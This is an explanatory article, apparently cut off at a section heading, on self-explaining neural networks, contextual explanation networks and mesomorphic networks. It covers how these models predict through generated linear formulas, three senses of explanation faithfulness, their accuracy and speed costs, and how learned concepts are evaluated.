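# Self-explaining neural networks and contextual explanation networks: building and checking models that predict through their own explanations

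## What it means to predict through an explanation

Self-explaining neural networks and contextual explanation networks make each prediction in two steps. Given a case, such as a loan application or a medical scan, the network first produces a small model that a person can read, usually a linear formula with a handful of terms. It then applies that formula to the case to get its prediction, so the formula also serves as the explanation. An ordinary neural network instead passes the input through many layers of arithmetic, and few of the intermediate numbers correspond to anything a person could name.

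The two designs date from 2017 and 2018. Both try to keep the readability of linear regression while removing its main weakness, that it uses one set of coefficients for every case. Most of the research since then concerns how much of that readability remains when the coefficients vary between cases.

### Linear models and logits

A linear model multiplies each feature of a case by a coefficient and adds up the products:

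f(x) = θ_0 + θ_1 x_1 + θ_2 x_2 + … + θ_n x_n

Here x_i is the value of a feature, θ_i is its coefficient, and θ_0 is an offset that belongs to no feature. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) give three reasons why people can understand such a model. Its features correspond to things that someone has observed or measured. Each coefficient shows how much its feature counts and in which direction. The features' contributions are also added separately, so a reader can judge income's contribution without considering debt.

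The coefficient θ_i is how much the score would change if the feature rose by one unit, and the product θ_i x_i is the feature's contribution, the amount it adds to the present score. Even these numbers can be hard to read, because the size of a coefficient depends on the unit of measurement. Debt in dollars and debt in thousands of dollars get very different coefficients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, add that no user can be expected to follow a formula in which hundreds or thousands of features matter.

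Many predictions are yes-or-no, such as whether an applicant will repay. A linear score can be any number, but a probability p must lie between 0 and 1. Logistic regression therefore treats the score as a logit, the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, and the probability rises with the logit, so a positive contribution always makes yes more likely. In *LiD-GLM*, Splittgerber, Koenen and colleagues (2026) explain that the same reasoning applies to generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. The function that links the score to the outcome always increases, so the sign and size of a coefficient show the direction and strength of the feature's effect.

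The sizes of contributions are comparable only on the logit scale. A contribution of 0.8 raises a probability of 50% to 69%, but it raises one of 95% only to 98%. With more than two classes, the model computes a separate score for each, and *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) interprets each class score as a separate regression.

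### Explaining a model after the fact

Most explanation methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain an already trained model without changing it, and the explanation plays no part in the model's prediction. The standard example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016.

LIME treats the trained model f as a black box and explains its output for one input x. It makes many altered copies of x by deleting parts of it, words from a text or patches from an image, and runs f on every copy. Each copy z gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from x, π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. LIME then looks for a linear model g, with only a few non-zero coefficients, that makes this weighted error small:

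Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all the copies, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts of the input remain in z. The coefficients of g are the explanation. For a loan model, the copies would be imaginary applicants with slightly different incomes and debts.

The method is useful and works on any model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The researchers also described two cases where the method can fail. If f bends sharply even close to x, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully there. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of present and absent patches can't explain why.

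Work on built-in explanations began with a different complaint. *Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) objects that post-hoc explanations require extra computation for every case and, more importantly, are "never the basis for the predictions made in the first place". LIME fits the explanation g after the model f has made its prediction, so g has no effect on that prediction. An error in g therefore doesn't reduce f's accuracy, and ordinary testing of f won't reveal it.

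*The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (2018) tested what happens when explanations rely on poor features, using networks that classified handwritten digits and film reviews. The experiment added increasing noise to the readable features used in the explanations but left the networks' own inputs clean. LIME still produced linear models that matched the networks' decisions almost perfectly, even when those features had become mostly noise. Contextual explanation networks, which had to predict through the same noisy features, lost accuracy as the noise grew. In that experiment, at least, anyone checking the error rate of the contextual explanation networks would have seen the effect of the poor features.

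Researchers have not settled on terms for models with built-in explanations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as synonyms. In *Interpretability and Explainability*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in calling these models "interpretable" and post-hoc methods "explainable", but note that many authors use the two words interchangeably. In work on language models, "self-explanation" usually means the model's verbal account of its own answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much such accounts help an observer predict what the model will do next. These accounts differ from built-in explanations because they contain no formula that produces the answer.

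### The parts of the hybrid, and a loan

The hybrid keeps the linear formula and lets the coefficients change from one input to the next:

f(x) = θ_0(x) + θ_1(x) h_1(x) + … + θ_k(x) h_k(x)

A model that predicts through an explanation has three parts. The generator network is an opaque neural network that maps the input to the coefficients θ_i(x). The features h_i(x) are the terms of the explanation, either the raw inputs or higher-level concepts. The combining rule, usually addition, turns the contributions θ_i(x)h_i(x) into a score.

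Suppose a bank uses such a model with two raw features, monthly income in thousands of dollars and existing debt in tens of thousands. An applicant who earns $4,000 a month and owes $20,000 has feature values of 4 and 2. The generator network takes these values and outputs a coefficient of 0.8 for income, a coefficient of −0.9 for debt, and an offset of −1.0. The model then calculates its prediction from the feature values, coefficients and offset by arithmetic.

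| | Value | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Debt | 2 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Offset | | | −1.0 |
| Score (logit) | | | 0.4 |

A logit of 0.4 corresponds to a repayment probability of about 60%, so a bank that lends above 50% approves the loan. The loan officer can see that income added 3.2 to the score and debt subtracted 1.8. For the next applicant, the model produces different coefficients and therefore a different table.

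Training uses no target values for the coefficients. It compares the final prediction with the known outcome and adjusts the generator network to reduce the error. Unless someone adds a further requirement, training corrects only errors in the prediction.

### Two founding designs and their ancestors

In contextual explanation networks, Al-Shedivat and colleagues divide the inputs into a context, which goes into the generator network, and attributes, which go into the model it generates. Their running example classifies households as poor or not poor, using a satellite image of the area as the context and answers to a household survey as the attributes. The same answer can therefore have a different weight in a city than in the countryside. The generated model may also be a small graphical model, which describes how several outputs depend on one another. In the self-explaining neural network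 of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, the generator network and the features use the same input. The features may be concepts that the network learns, and a term in the training objective penalizes coefficients that change sharply between similar inputs. Hammer and colleagues study a simpler related model, the interpretable mesomorphic network, which generates regression coefficients for the columns of a table.

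Statisticians had let coefficients vary long before this. In 1993 Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani set out the varying-coefficient model, in which every coefficient is a smooth function of some other variable, its "effect modifier":

score = β_0 + Σ x_j β_j(r_j)

The coefficient of debt, for example, might vary with the applicant's age, the modifier r_j. Fan and Zhang (1999) credit Hastie and Tibshirani, together with Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu (1991), with showing the potential of letting coefficients vary. Marcinkevičs and Vogt connect both neural designs to this idea. In a contextual explanation network, the context is the effect modifier, while in a self-explaining network the features modify their own coefficients. In the statistical form above, each β_j is a smooth function of a single variable, and an analyst can plot it. A generator network, however, may take in thousands of pixels,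 and its output can change abruptly from one image to the next.

The other precursor comes from machine learning. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) trained many separate networks, or experts, together so that each learned to handle a subset of the cases. When the task was distinguishing vowels, the procedure split the problem into parts that very simple networks could solve. Another network, the gate, sets each expert's weight for a given input. If the experts are linear models, the gate in effect selects a readable formula for each case. Al-Shedivat and colleagues include such a mixture as one option for the generator network.

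The explanation designs belong to a wider family now called *hypernetworks*, which are networks that output the weights of another network. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) traces this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1992 work. The explanation designs add the restriction that the generated model must be simple enough for a person to read.

### Three senses of "faithful"

Whether such an explanation is faithful depends on what "faithful" means. The literature conflates three senses of the word, each stronger than the last, and the architecture alone guarantees only the weakest.

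The weakest property is that the contributions shown, plus the offset, add up exactly to the score. The loan table has this property, and so will every table the model produces, however it is trained, because the model computes its score by doing that addition. But post-hoc methods can offer much the same property. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) constrains its linear explanations to agree exactly with the black box at the input being explained, although the black box doesn't use them to make its prediction.

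Many different sets of coefficients also give the same sum. Hammer and colleagues give the example of a true relationship y = x_1 + 3x_2 with input (2, 4), where the right answer is 14. The true coefficients (1, 3) give 14, but so do (7, 0), which make the second feature look irrelevant. Any black box F can be written as the hybrid if the generator network outputs F(x) as the offset and sets all the other coefficients to zero. The table then adds up to the prediction without explaining it. The result of the experiment with noisy features therefore depends on the generator network being able to blend only a limited set of linear models. If it had been free to choose any offset, it could have bypassed the noisy features without necessarily losing accuracy.

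Hammer and colleagues saw nearly this happen in a trained network. On synthetic data, at a point where the true effects of two features were 0.67 and 0.90, the network gave them coefficients of −0.005 and 0.009 and predicted almost entirely through the offset. Its squared error on test data was 0.0115, close to the 0.0100 of the true function, so the problem could not be detected from accuracy alone.

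Local effect is a stronger promise, namely that each coefficient shows how the score changes when its feature changes a little. In an ordinary linear model this comes for free. In the hybrid, a change in income also changes what the generator network outputs, and the product rule of calculus gives the slope of the score with respect to x_1 as

θ_1(x) + x_1 · ∂θ_1/∂x_1 + x_2 · ∂θ_2/∂x_1 + ∂θ_0/∂x_1

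Only the term θ_1(x) appears in the explanation. Suppose the bank's generator network sets the income coefficient to 2.0 − 0.3x_1 and keeps the other two numbers fixed. At an income of 4, the coefficient is the 0.8 in the table, but the slope of the score with respect to income is 0.8 + 4 × (−0.3) = −0.4. If the applicant gets a raise to 5,000 dollars a month, the coefficient drops to 0.5, the contribution of income falls from 3.2 to 2.5, and the score falls to −0.3. The probability is now 43%, and the bank refuses the loan. In both tables, the income coefficient is positive and the contributions sum correctly to the score.

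When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the design, they wrote that without further constraints the model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network. They therefore require the slope of the whole model to stay close to the coefficients around each input. Splittgerber and colleagues similarly object that in earlier hybrids that combine a linear model with an unrestricted network, nobody can guarantee how far the learned linear weights describe what the model does. Ji and colleagues warn that in self-interpretable networks generally, having a separate structure for contributions does not make those contributions meaningful.

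If the generator network takes only the context as input, and the attributes can change while the context stays the same, then the coefficients stay fixed as the attributes change. Each coefficient is then the true slope, or local effect, of its attribute. For example, a survey answer can change without any change in the satellite image. This doesn't hold when the attributes come from the same data as the context, as when both are versions of one photograph.

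Even then, the explanation may not meet the strongest promise, full dependence, which requires it to include everything the prediction depends on, even what acts only through the generator network. For example, the bank's model could be changed so that the generator network takes only the applicant's district as input. For one district it outputs the coefficients in the table, and for another it changes only the debt coefficient, from −0.9 to −1.4. In the second district, the same applicant, with the same income and debt, scores 3.2 − 2.8 − 1.0 = −0.6, a probability of 35%, and is refused. Every coefficient is an exact slope, but the explanation attributes the refusal to the debt and omits the district, which made the difference between the two decisions.

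Current systems still have this gap. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) use a large pretrained model for tables. For each query, they use it to find similar training rows, then fit part of the linear formula to those rows. The feature contributions and a baseline sum exactly to each class score. Eisenberg et al. acknowledge that these contributions do not show how the features influenced the choice of rows or the fitted coefficients.

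## Generating a separate linear model for each input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola build the self-explaining neural network from linear regression by loosening one restriction at a time. First, a generator network computes the coefficients from the input, so in a loan model, for example, each applicant gets a separate formula. For that formula to remain useful as an explanation, the coefficients should change more slowly than the inputs, so that the model behaves almost like an ordinary regression around any one applicant.

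They then replace the raw inputs with concepts, h_1(x) to h_k(x), because people looking at a picture notice strokes and shapes rather than pixels. Each concept is a number that measures how strongly something is present. A designer can write the concepts by hand or let the network learn them. For the loan, one hand-made concept might be the applicant's debt in months of income, which is 5 for someone who earns $4,000 a month and owes $20,000.

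The last restriction is on how the model combines the contributions. It may use a more general function g instead of a plain sum, as long as a reader can still tell what each contribution did. Multiplying the contributions would violate this restriction, because the effect of the income term would then depend on the size of the debt term.

### Definition 3.3 and its five conditions

The paper's Definition 3.3 gathers these steps into one formula:

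f(x) = g(θ_1(x)h_1(x), …, θ_k(x)h_k(x))

The explanation of f(x) is the set of pairs (h_i(x), θ_i(x)), which match each concept with its coefficient. The formula has no offset term, but a model can include one as the coefficient of an extra concept that always equals 1. A model of this form counts as self-explaining if it meets five conditions.

| Condition | What it is for | What secures it |
|---|---|---|
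| P1: g is monotone and completely additively separable | The reader can judge each contribution on its own | Architecture, through the choice of g |
| P2: g never falls when a contribution θ_i(x)h_i(x) rises | A larger contribution never counts against the outcome | Architecture, through the choice of g |
| P3: θ is locally difference-bounded by h | Similar cases get similar coefficients | Training, through the gradient penalty |
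| P4: each h_i(x) is an interpretable representation of x | The terms mean something to the reader | The designer |
| P5: k is small | The explanation is short enough to take in | The designer |

A plain sum and a weighted sum with positive weights both satisfy P1 and P2. The weights add little, because the generator network could multiply its coefficients by them instead. The definition gives no test or numerical threshold for P4 or P5, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave to people who know the application.

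P3 needs a closer look. For every input x_0 there must be a distance δ > 0 and a number L such that every x within δ of x_0 satisfies

‖θ(x) − θ(x_0)‖ ≤ L · ‖h(x) − h(x_0)‖

The coefficients may change by at most L times the change in the concepts. L can vary across the input space, because a single limit for all inputs could be too strict for irregular data.

P3 is a weak condition when the features are the raw inputs. The output of an ordinary neural network doesn't jump, so some L will bound its rate of change, even if that L is enormous. The earlier bank model with an income coefficient of 2.0 − 0.3x_1 meets P3 with L = 0.3 and also meets the other four conditions, yet a raise turned an approval into a refusal. A model can therefore satisfy Definition 3.3 even if its coefficients are not local effects. The gradient penalty used in training is stricter than the definition because it pushes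 the coefficients towards the slope of the whole model.

P3 becomes strict when the concepts discard information. Suppose the bank's only concept is months of income owed. An applicant with an income of $4,000 and a debt of $20,000 has the value 5, as does one with $8,000 and $40,000, and as do all the applicants on the straight line between them. Along that line the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, so the coefficient can't change, and both applicants must get the same score. If this model met P3 exactly, it could use only the ratio of debt to income. But training only penalizes departures from P3, so a real network may still use other information about an applicant.

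### The parts of the network

For tabular data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the raw columns as features, so the model has no concept encoder. The generator network has layers of ten, five and five units before its output, and the combining rule is a sum. They tested this version on several standard datasets from the UCI repository and on COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants.

In the version for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the concept encoder learns its concepts. It passes the image through two convolutional layers, which scan it with 10 and then 20 small filters, and a final layer outputs the c concept values. The generator network has convolutional layers of the same size but outputs 10c numbers, one coefficient for each pairing of a concept with a digit, so five concepts require 50 coefficients. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories,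 the encoder is the same but the generator network has five convolutional layers with 64 to 512 filters each.

The two researchers make the generator network larger so that the model remains powerful even when h passes the raw inputs through unchanged. A large encoder would also be risky, since it could compute the digit's identity and output that as a "concept". The drawback of a large generator is that most of the computation then happens in a network nobody can read.

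With ten classes, the model computes ten scores, but the explanation normally shows only the coefficients for the predicted class. This can mislead readers because the probabilities depend on the differences between scores. Suppose a concept adds 2.0 to the score for the digit 7 and 3.0 to the score for the digit 1. If the model predicts 7, the explanation would list the concept as evidence for 7, even though it moved the odds towards 1. Readers need the contributions for both digits to see this.

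Problems with two classes allow a simpler design. In *ECG-IMN*, Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues (2026) tested two layouts for separating normal from abnormal heart tracings. One computes a single score, so a positive contribution supports disease and a negative one supports a normal heart. The other generates separate weights for each class, so the same stretch of a tracing can support both.

The generator can also be a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assigns probabilities to whole functions. Seitz (2021), in *Self-explaining variational posterior distributions for Gaussian Process models*, computes each coefficient this way, so an analyst can state beforehand that a coefficient is probably constant and how much it might vary. A neural generator offers no comparable way to include such knowledge. Seitz compared the two kinds of generator on four regression datasets, aiming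 only to show that the Gaussian process version performed about as well.

### Mesomorphic networks: one regression per row

In *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, published in 2023 and presented at NeurIPS in 2024, Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka simplified the design to the parts needed for tabular data. "Mesomorphic", a chemistry term for an intermediate phase of matter such as a liquid crystal, here describes a network that is deep overall but linear for each row.

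A row with M features enters a hypernetwork, which serves as the generator network. For C classes, it outputs C × (M + 1) numbers, that is, one coefficient per feature and an intercept for each class. The model applies each class's formula to the same row and converts the scores into probabilities. Training minimizes

Σ [ prediction error for row n + λ · ‖w(x_n)‖_1 ]

where w(x_n) stands for all the numbers generated for row n and ‖w(x_n)‖_1 is the sum of their absolute values. This L1 penalty is meant to keep the formulas sparse, though Hammer and colleagues later found that it can make the coefficients more misleading. There are no learned concepts and there is no gradient penalty.

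This objective does not reward the network for generating similar formulas for similar rows. Kadra and colleagues argue that the network learns to do so anyway, because all rows share one hypernetwork. They checked this on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, which the complete model classified perfectly. They then applied the linear formula generated for one point to that point's neighbours. It classified 84% correctly when they used the ten nearest points from each crescent, and 77% with the nearest 200, so the formulas carry over to nearby points, but imperfectly.

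Kadra and colleagues scale all features to the same mean and variance so that the contributions are comparable. They justify reading a contribution as the feature's impact by calculating how the score would change if the feature were set to zero. But this calculation keeps the generated coefficients fixed, while the full network would generate new ones for the altered row. Averaging the absolute contributions over all rows ranks the features for the whole dataset. When the task was to distinguish edible from poisonous mushrooms, odour ranked first, as expected, because odour alone allows more than 98.5% accuracy.

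Another way to make a network readable is to give every feature its own small network and add up the outputs, as neural additive models do. An analyst can then plot each feature's effect as one curve. *LocalGLMnet* (2021), which presents a related design for tabular data, argues that such parallel networks can't learn how features interact. A hypernetwork reads the entire row, so the coefficient of debt can depend on income, but the analyst can no longer plot each feature's effect as a single curve.

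Condition P5 is harder to meet for tables with many columns. One dataset used to test mesomorphic networks has about 7,200 features and ten classes, so the network generates more than 72,000 coefficients for every row. Even the linear model for a single class has thousands of terms, and the explanation is readable only if nearly all of them are negligible.

### Fixed and variable intercepts

A designer must also decide whether the intercept is the same for every input. Kadra and colleagues generate it along with the coefficients, and Thambawita and colleagues use a separate small generator for it. An intercept that varies can account for almost the whole prediction, as it did in the network that Hammer and colleagues examined.

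A fixed intercept prevents this, but it also makes true local effects impossible for some functions. Hammer and colleagues used the test function y = 1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2, in which the effect of each feature depends on the other. At x_1 = 2 and x_2 = 3, y is 12. The slope is 1 + x_2 = 4 for the first feature and 1 + x_1 = 3 for the second, so the contributions are 8 and 9. These add up to 17, so the intercept must be −5 for the model to output 12. In general, the required intercept is 1 − x_1x_2, which changes with the input.

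With the intercept fixed at 1, the model can still predict perfectly. Coefficients of 4 and 1 give 8 + 3 + 1 = 12, and coefficients of 1 and 3 give 2 + 9 + 1 = 12. Each solution assigns the entire interaction to one of the two features, and both fit the data equally well. Whether to fix the intercept therefore depends on what the explanation is for. If the coefficients are to be slopes, the intercept has to vary, and something else has to keep it from producing the prediction on its own.

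The intercept also depends on which value of each feature counts as zero. In the loan table, income's contribution of 3.2 was relative to an applicant who earns nothing, which is not a very natural comparison. Eisenberg and colleagues subtract the average of each feature first. If the average income were $3,500 a month, the applicant's $4,000 would contribute 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the other 2.8 would move into the baseline. The coefficient and the prediction would not change, but income would look far less important.

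Eisenberg and colleagues' system, TICL³, penalizes the coefficients but not the intercept. In one test of its main version, every row had some non-zero contributions. A faster version blends linear models fitted in advance and has a much stronger L1 penalty. In that version, all the coefficients for the predicted class were zero for 43.8% of the real-data rows tested and 73.3% of the synthetic ones. Predictions for those rows could differ only through the blending of the intercepts, so the explanations gave no information about the features. The researchers therefore treat the faster version as a way to save time, not as an equally good source of explanations.

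### What the design costs in accuracy

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded in 2018 that their models perform about as well as ordinary networks. The best evidence comes from MNIST. Without the gradient penalty, their network classified 99.11% of the test digits correctly, slightly above typical results for LeNet, the small network whose layout it follows. At the strongest penalty they tried, accuracy fell to 98.7%, which means 130 errors on the 10,000 test images instead of 89.

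The other results from that paper are weaker evidence about how much accuracy the model loses relative to a black box. On COMPAS it reached 82.02% accuracy, against 78.54% for logistic regression, so letting the coefficients vary helped, but the comparison includes no black box. The labels were also risk scores from a company's proprietary algorithm, so the model learned to reproduce those scores, not to predict reoffending. On CIFAR-10 it reached 78.56%, which the paper calls on par for regularized models of that size, but it gives no figure for a matched model. For the UCI datasets, the paper describes accuracy as competitive but gives no numbers.

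Kadra and colleagues ran a broader and better matched test, comparing the mesomorphic network with TabResNet, a black box of nearly the same architecture, on 35 classification datasets with between 690 and 539,383 rows. They measured AUROC, which for two classes is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. They ranked the methods on each dataset and tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. The mesomorphic network ranked significantly better than logistic regression and decision trees. It did not differ significantly from TabResNet or from CatBoost, a strong method that combines many decision trees.

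A rank test ignores the size of the differences, and a non-significant result doesn't show that the methods perform equally well. With default settings on the dataset with about 7,200 features, the mesomorphic network scored 0.817, TabResNet 0.838 and CatBoost 0.895. The tuned mesomorphic network has no results on three datasets because the runs failed, but the default settings led to the same overall conclusions. A small image experiment on CIFAR-10 was consistent with the tables. A large pretrained network averaged 88.76% over five runs and its mesomorphic version 87.49%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

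The mesomorphic network's advantage over logistic regression depends heavily on the data. In June 2026 Hammer and colleagues retested the methods on seven datasets chosen because standard methods do relatively poorly on them. Mean AUROC was 0.808 for the mesomorphic network, 0.787 for TabResNet, 0.820 for logistic regression and 0.829 for CatBoost. Kadra and colleagues' earlier runs with default settings also show no advantage on these seven datasets, where the mesomorphic network and logistic regression both average 0.821. The large gains came on other datasets, such as one of jungle chess positions, where logistic regression scored 0.797 and the mesomorphic network 0.978. The design seems to lose little performance compared with a similar black box, but on some datasets logistic regression does just as well and has only one set of coefficients to explain.

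The strongest black-box models for tables are now foundation models, which are pretrained and need no training on a new table. TICL³ fits its linear formulas to the predictions of one of them, TabICLv2. Eisenberg and colleagues reported in October 2026 that TICL³ came within 1.1 percentage points of TabICLv2's accuracy on average and beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 evaluations. On ten datasets, a single linear model shared by all rows reached 76.13% accuracy, and adding a correction for each row raised this to 89.90%. Those tests used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, and the main comparison did not include mesomorphic networks.

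### What it costs in time

A generated explanation arrives with the prediction. The usual alternative is SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates each feature's contribution by running the trained model many times with different features removed. Kadra and colleagues timed both on three datasets, in seconds:

| | Credit-g | Adult | Christine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesomorphic network | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
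| SHAP on TabResNet | 17.69 | 565.11 | 228.31 |
| SHAP on CatBoost | 4.55 | 66.89 | 4,317.61 |

Generating the coefficients adds little time to an ordinary prediction. Across the benchmark, the median prediction time was 0.025 seconds for the mesomorphic network and 0.020 seconds for TabResNet. SHAP measures how a model's output changes when features are removed, which a generated coefficient need not reflect, so a timing comparison with SHAP is between methods that provide different information.

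TICL³ is slower than TabICLv2 at prediction alone because it fits a new regression for every row. Over 69 datasets, its main version took 6.8 seconds per dataset on average, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single copy of TabICLv2. But TICL³ needed only about 27 milliseconds to both predict and explain one row, compared with 14.6 seconds when LIME supplied the explanation.

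## Choosing the features an explanation is written in

The loan table is readable because everyone knows what income and debt are. If its rows were labeled "concept 1" and "concept 2", the contributions would still add up exactly, but the loan officer would learn almost nothing from them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave the choice of features to the designer, who can use raw inputs, handmade attributes, concepts the network learns, or similarity to typical cases.

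### Raw inputs and hand-made attributes

Raw inputs are a reasonable choice when there are few of them and each means something by itself, as in most tables. But even a small MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and no single pixel means anything. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add that explanations in pixels tend to be noisy, respond to artefacts that nobody can see, and may change when every pixel's value shifts by the same amount. Pixels can instead be summed in groups, h(x) = Ax, where A is a matrix of ones and zeros that assigns pixels to regions. The explanation then has fewer terms, but viewers rarely look for the total brightness of a region.

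Hand-made attributes are better where experts already know what matters and someone can measure it. Doctors who examine tissue for cancer look at how rugged, irregular or elongated it is, so an explanation in those terms would use their own vocabulary. Al-Shedivat and colleagues used 65 answers from a living-standards survey to classify households in Uganda. For film reviews, they tried the 5,000 most frequent words as attributes, and also tried 100 topics from a separately trained topic model. A reader can identify such a topic only from its leading words, such as "kid", "child", "disney" and "family", and has to guess what they have in common.

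A hand-made feature can also be unreadable. For images, Al-Shedivat and colleagues used HOG descriptors, which record the directions of edges in small blocks, and few people could interpret a large coefficient on one of them. On CIFAR-10, a single linear model had an error of 60.1% with shrunken grey images as features and 48.6% with HOG. The choice of features hardly affected the contextual explanation network, because its generator network saw the full image in both cases. Its error was 9.6% with grey images and 9.2% with HOG, against 9.4% for an ordinary network.

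### When poor features show up as errors

Noisy features made contextual explanation networks less accurate, while LIME still matched the black box almost perfectly. Al-Shedivat and colleagues repeated the comparison with only a random subset of the features. LIME again matched the ordinary networks' decisions, and the contextual explanation networks lost accuracy roughly in proportion to the number of features removed.

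Because LIME fits its coefficients to the black box's answer, it can usually reproduce that answer with some combination of many noisy features. A contextual explanation network computes its coefficients from the context alone, so it can't adjust them to the noise in a particular case.

Suppose a fault in the bank's records replaces each applicant's debt with a random number between 0 and 4. With the coefficients in the loan table, the same applicant's score could then be anything from −1.4 to 2.2, and many decisions would be wrong. Now suppose a black box with correct records gives the applicant a score of 0.4, and the faulty record shows a debt of 3. A post-hoc explanation can keep the other terms and give debt a coefficient of −0.6. Its contributions are 3.2, −1.8 and −1.0, which still add up to 0.4 although the debt figure is meaningless.

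The built-in model's errors can reveal poor features, but not always, because a generator network that can choose the offset freely can predict without using the features. Al-Shedivat and colleagues point out that the network may learn to ignore the features when the context already predicts the outcome or the features predict it poorly. A clean image of a digit, for example, is enough context to predict the digit.

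Accuracy also doesn't show whether informative features are readable. A network that predicts through five obscure numbers may be just as accurate as one that predicts through five familiar measurements. This is the main difficulty when the network learns its own features.

### How the 2018 design learns concepts

When no expert can supply the features, a model can learn concepts to use instead. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola require that the concepts keep the relevant information about the input (*fidelity*), that a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to represent each input (*diversity*), and that a person can understand each concept immediately (*grounding*).

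For fidelity they train the concept encoder h as part of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The encoder turns an image x into a few concept values, and a decoder turns those values back into an image x̂ = h_dec(h(x)). If the concepts have lost too much, the rebuilt image is poor. The full training objective is

L_y(f(x), y) + λ · L_θ(f) + ξ · L_h(x, x̂)

The first term is the prediction error and the second is the gradient penalty. The third, the concept part, measures how much x̂ differs from x, and ξ sets its weight. Training minimizes all three terms together, so the concepts have to support both the prediction and the reconstruction.

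Diversity is supposed to come from sparsity, which means that only a few concepts are active for any one input. The formula shows no separate term for this, although the paper's appendix calls ξ the strength of sparsity and sets it to 0.00002. Four graduate students at the University of Amsterdam who rebuilt the design, Elbaghdadi, Hussain and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, spell the concept part out as a sum of two penalties:

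L_h = reconstruction error + s · sparsity penalty

The sample settings in the code repository for *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* give the whole concept part a weight of 1 and set s to 0.00002.

After training, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ground each concept by collecting the few training examples with the highest values of h_i(x) and showing them as a grid, from which the reader works out what the examples share. They also suggest constructing an artificial image that activates only one concept, or inspecting the encoder's filters, but they did not test either alternative.

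On MNIST, the two researchers interpreted one concept as diagonal strokes, because its grid consisted mostly of sevens, and another as stylized twos. On CIFAR-10, the concepts mostly reflected dominant colours and simple patterns such as stripes. When the network misclassified a deer as a ship, the explanation appeared to show that the blue background had counted against "deer". The only evidence that the concept stands for a blue background is the researchers' reading of its grid, so the diagnosis is useful only if that reading is correct.

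### Why sparsity and top examples are not enough

A reviewer of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's paper objected that an autoencoder gives no guarantee that its features are more interpretable than the input. To give one, the reconstruction error would have to measure whether interpretable features are preserved, and a designer could define such a measure only by knowing those features in advance. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, which describes another re-implementation, argues that an autoencoder guarantees none of the three requirements. The concept values may change sharply between similar images or record details irrelevant to the prediction, and one concept may combine several properties.

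Sparsity does not prevent this mixing, because it limits how many concepts are active at once but not what each one represents. Elbaghdadi and colleagues give the example of a concept that represents both the thickness and the roundness of a digit. Two concepts could also respond to the same property in different images and never be active together. In the extreme case, a network could have one concept for each digit. Its concepts would be perfectly sparse and would not overlap, but each would be the answer itself, which is a form of label leakage.

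The top examples are also ambiguous. A grid of thin, slanted sevens might illustrate slant, thinness or the digit itself. The grid shows only the images with the highest values, whereas most predictions involve values in the middle of the range. Elbaghdadi and colleagues add that choosing the highest values is arbitrary, since the examples with the lowest values could suggest a different interpretation of the same concept.

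Simple algebra supports this last objection. If the encoder can output negative values, we can reverse the sign of one concept, h_i(x), and of its coefficient, θ_i(x), for every input, and adjust the decoder to match. Every contribution, prediction and reconstruction stays the same. But the images that had the lowest values for that concept now have the highest, so the reader sees a different grid for what is in effect the same model.

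### The Amsterdam re-implementation

Elbaghdadi and colleagues wrote their code from scratch because the original code had not been officially released and the public version seemed to contain a major bug. Their accuracies were close to the published ones, at 98.9% on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS, where the original paper reported 82.02%. They noted that both datasets are simple, so these results don't show that the design can match the best black-box models.

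Two other results were less favourable. Accuracy fell as they strengthened the gradient penalty, as in the original paper, but by considerably more. They also found that explanations that made sense were rare and not representative. They concluded that good explanations were in that sense not reproducible, though they thought it too harsh to call the original results invalid.

The students judged for themselves whether an explanation made sense, as in the original paper. But checking how often good explanations occur is a harder test than presenting selected ones. *Evaluating Explainable AI. A Comparative Study of SENN, IG, and LIME*, a 2024–25 course project by Gandini and Genoni at the University of Trento, reached a similar verdict. On MNIST, they found that the self-explaining network gave no meaningful explanations, while LIME and another post-hoc method gave more faithful and readable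 ones. They used the Amsterdam code, so any fault in that code would affect both studies.

### Replacing the encoder with a β-VAE

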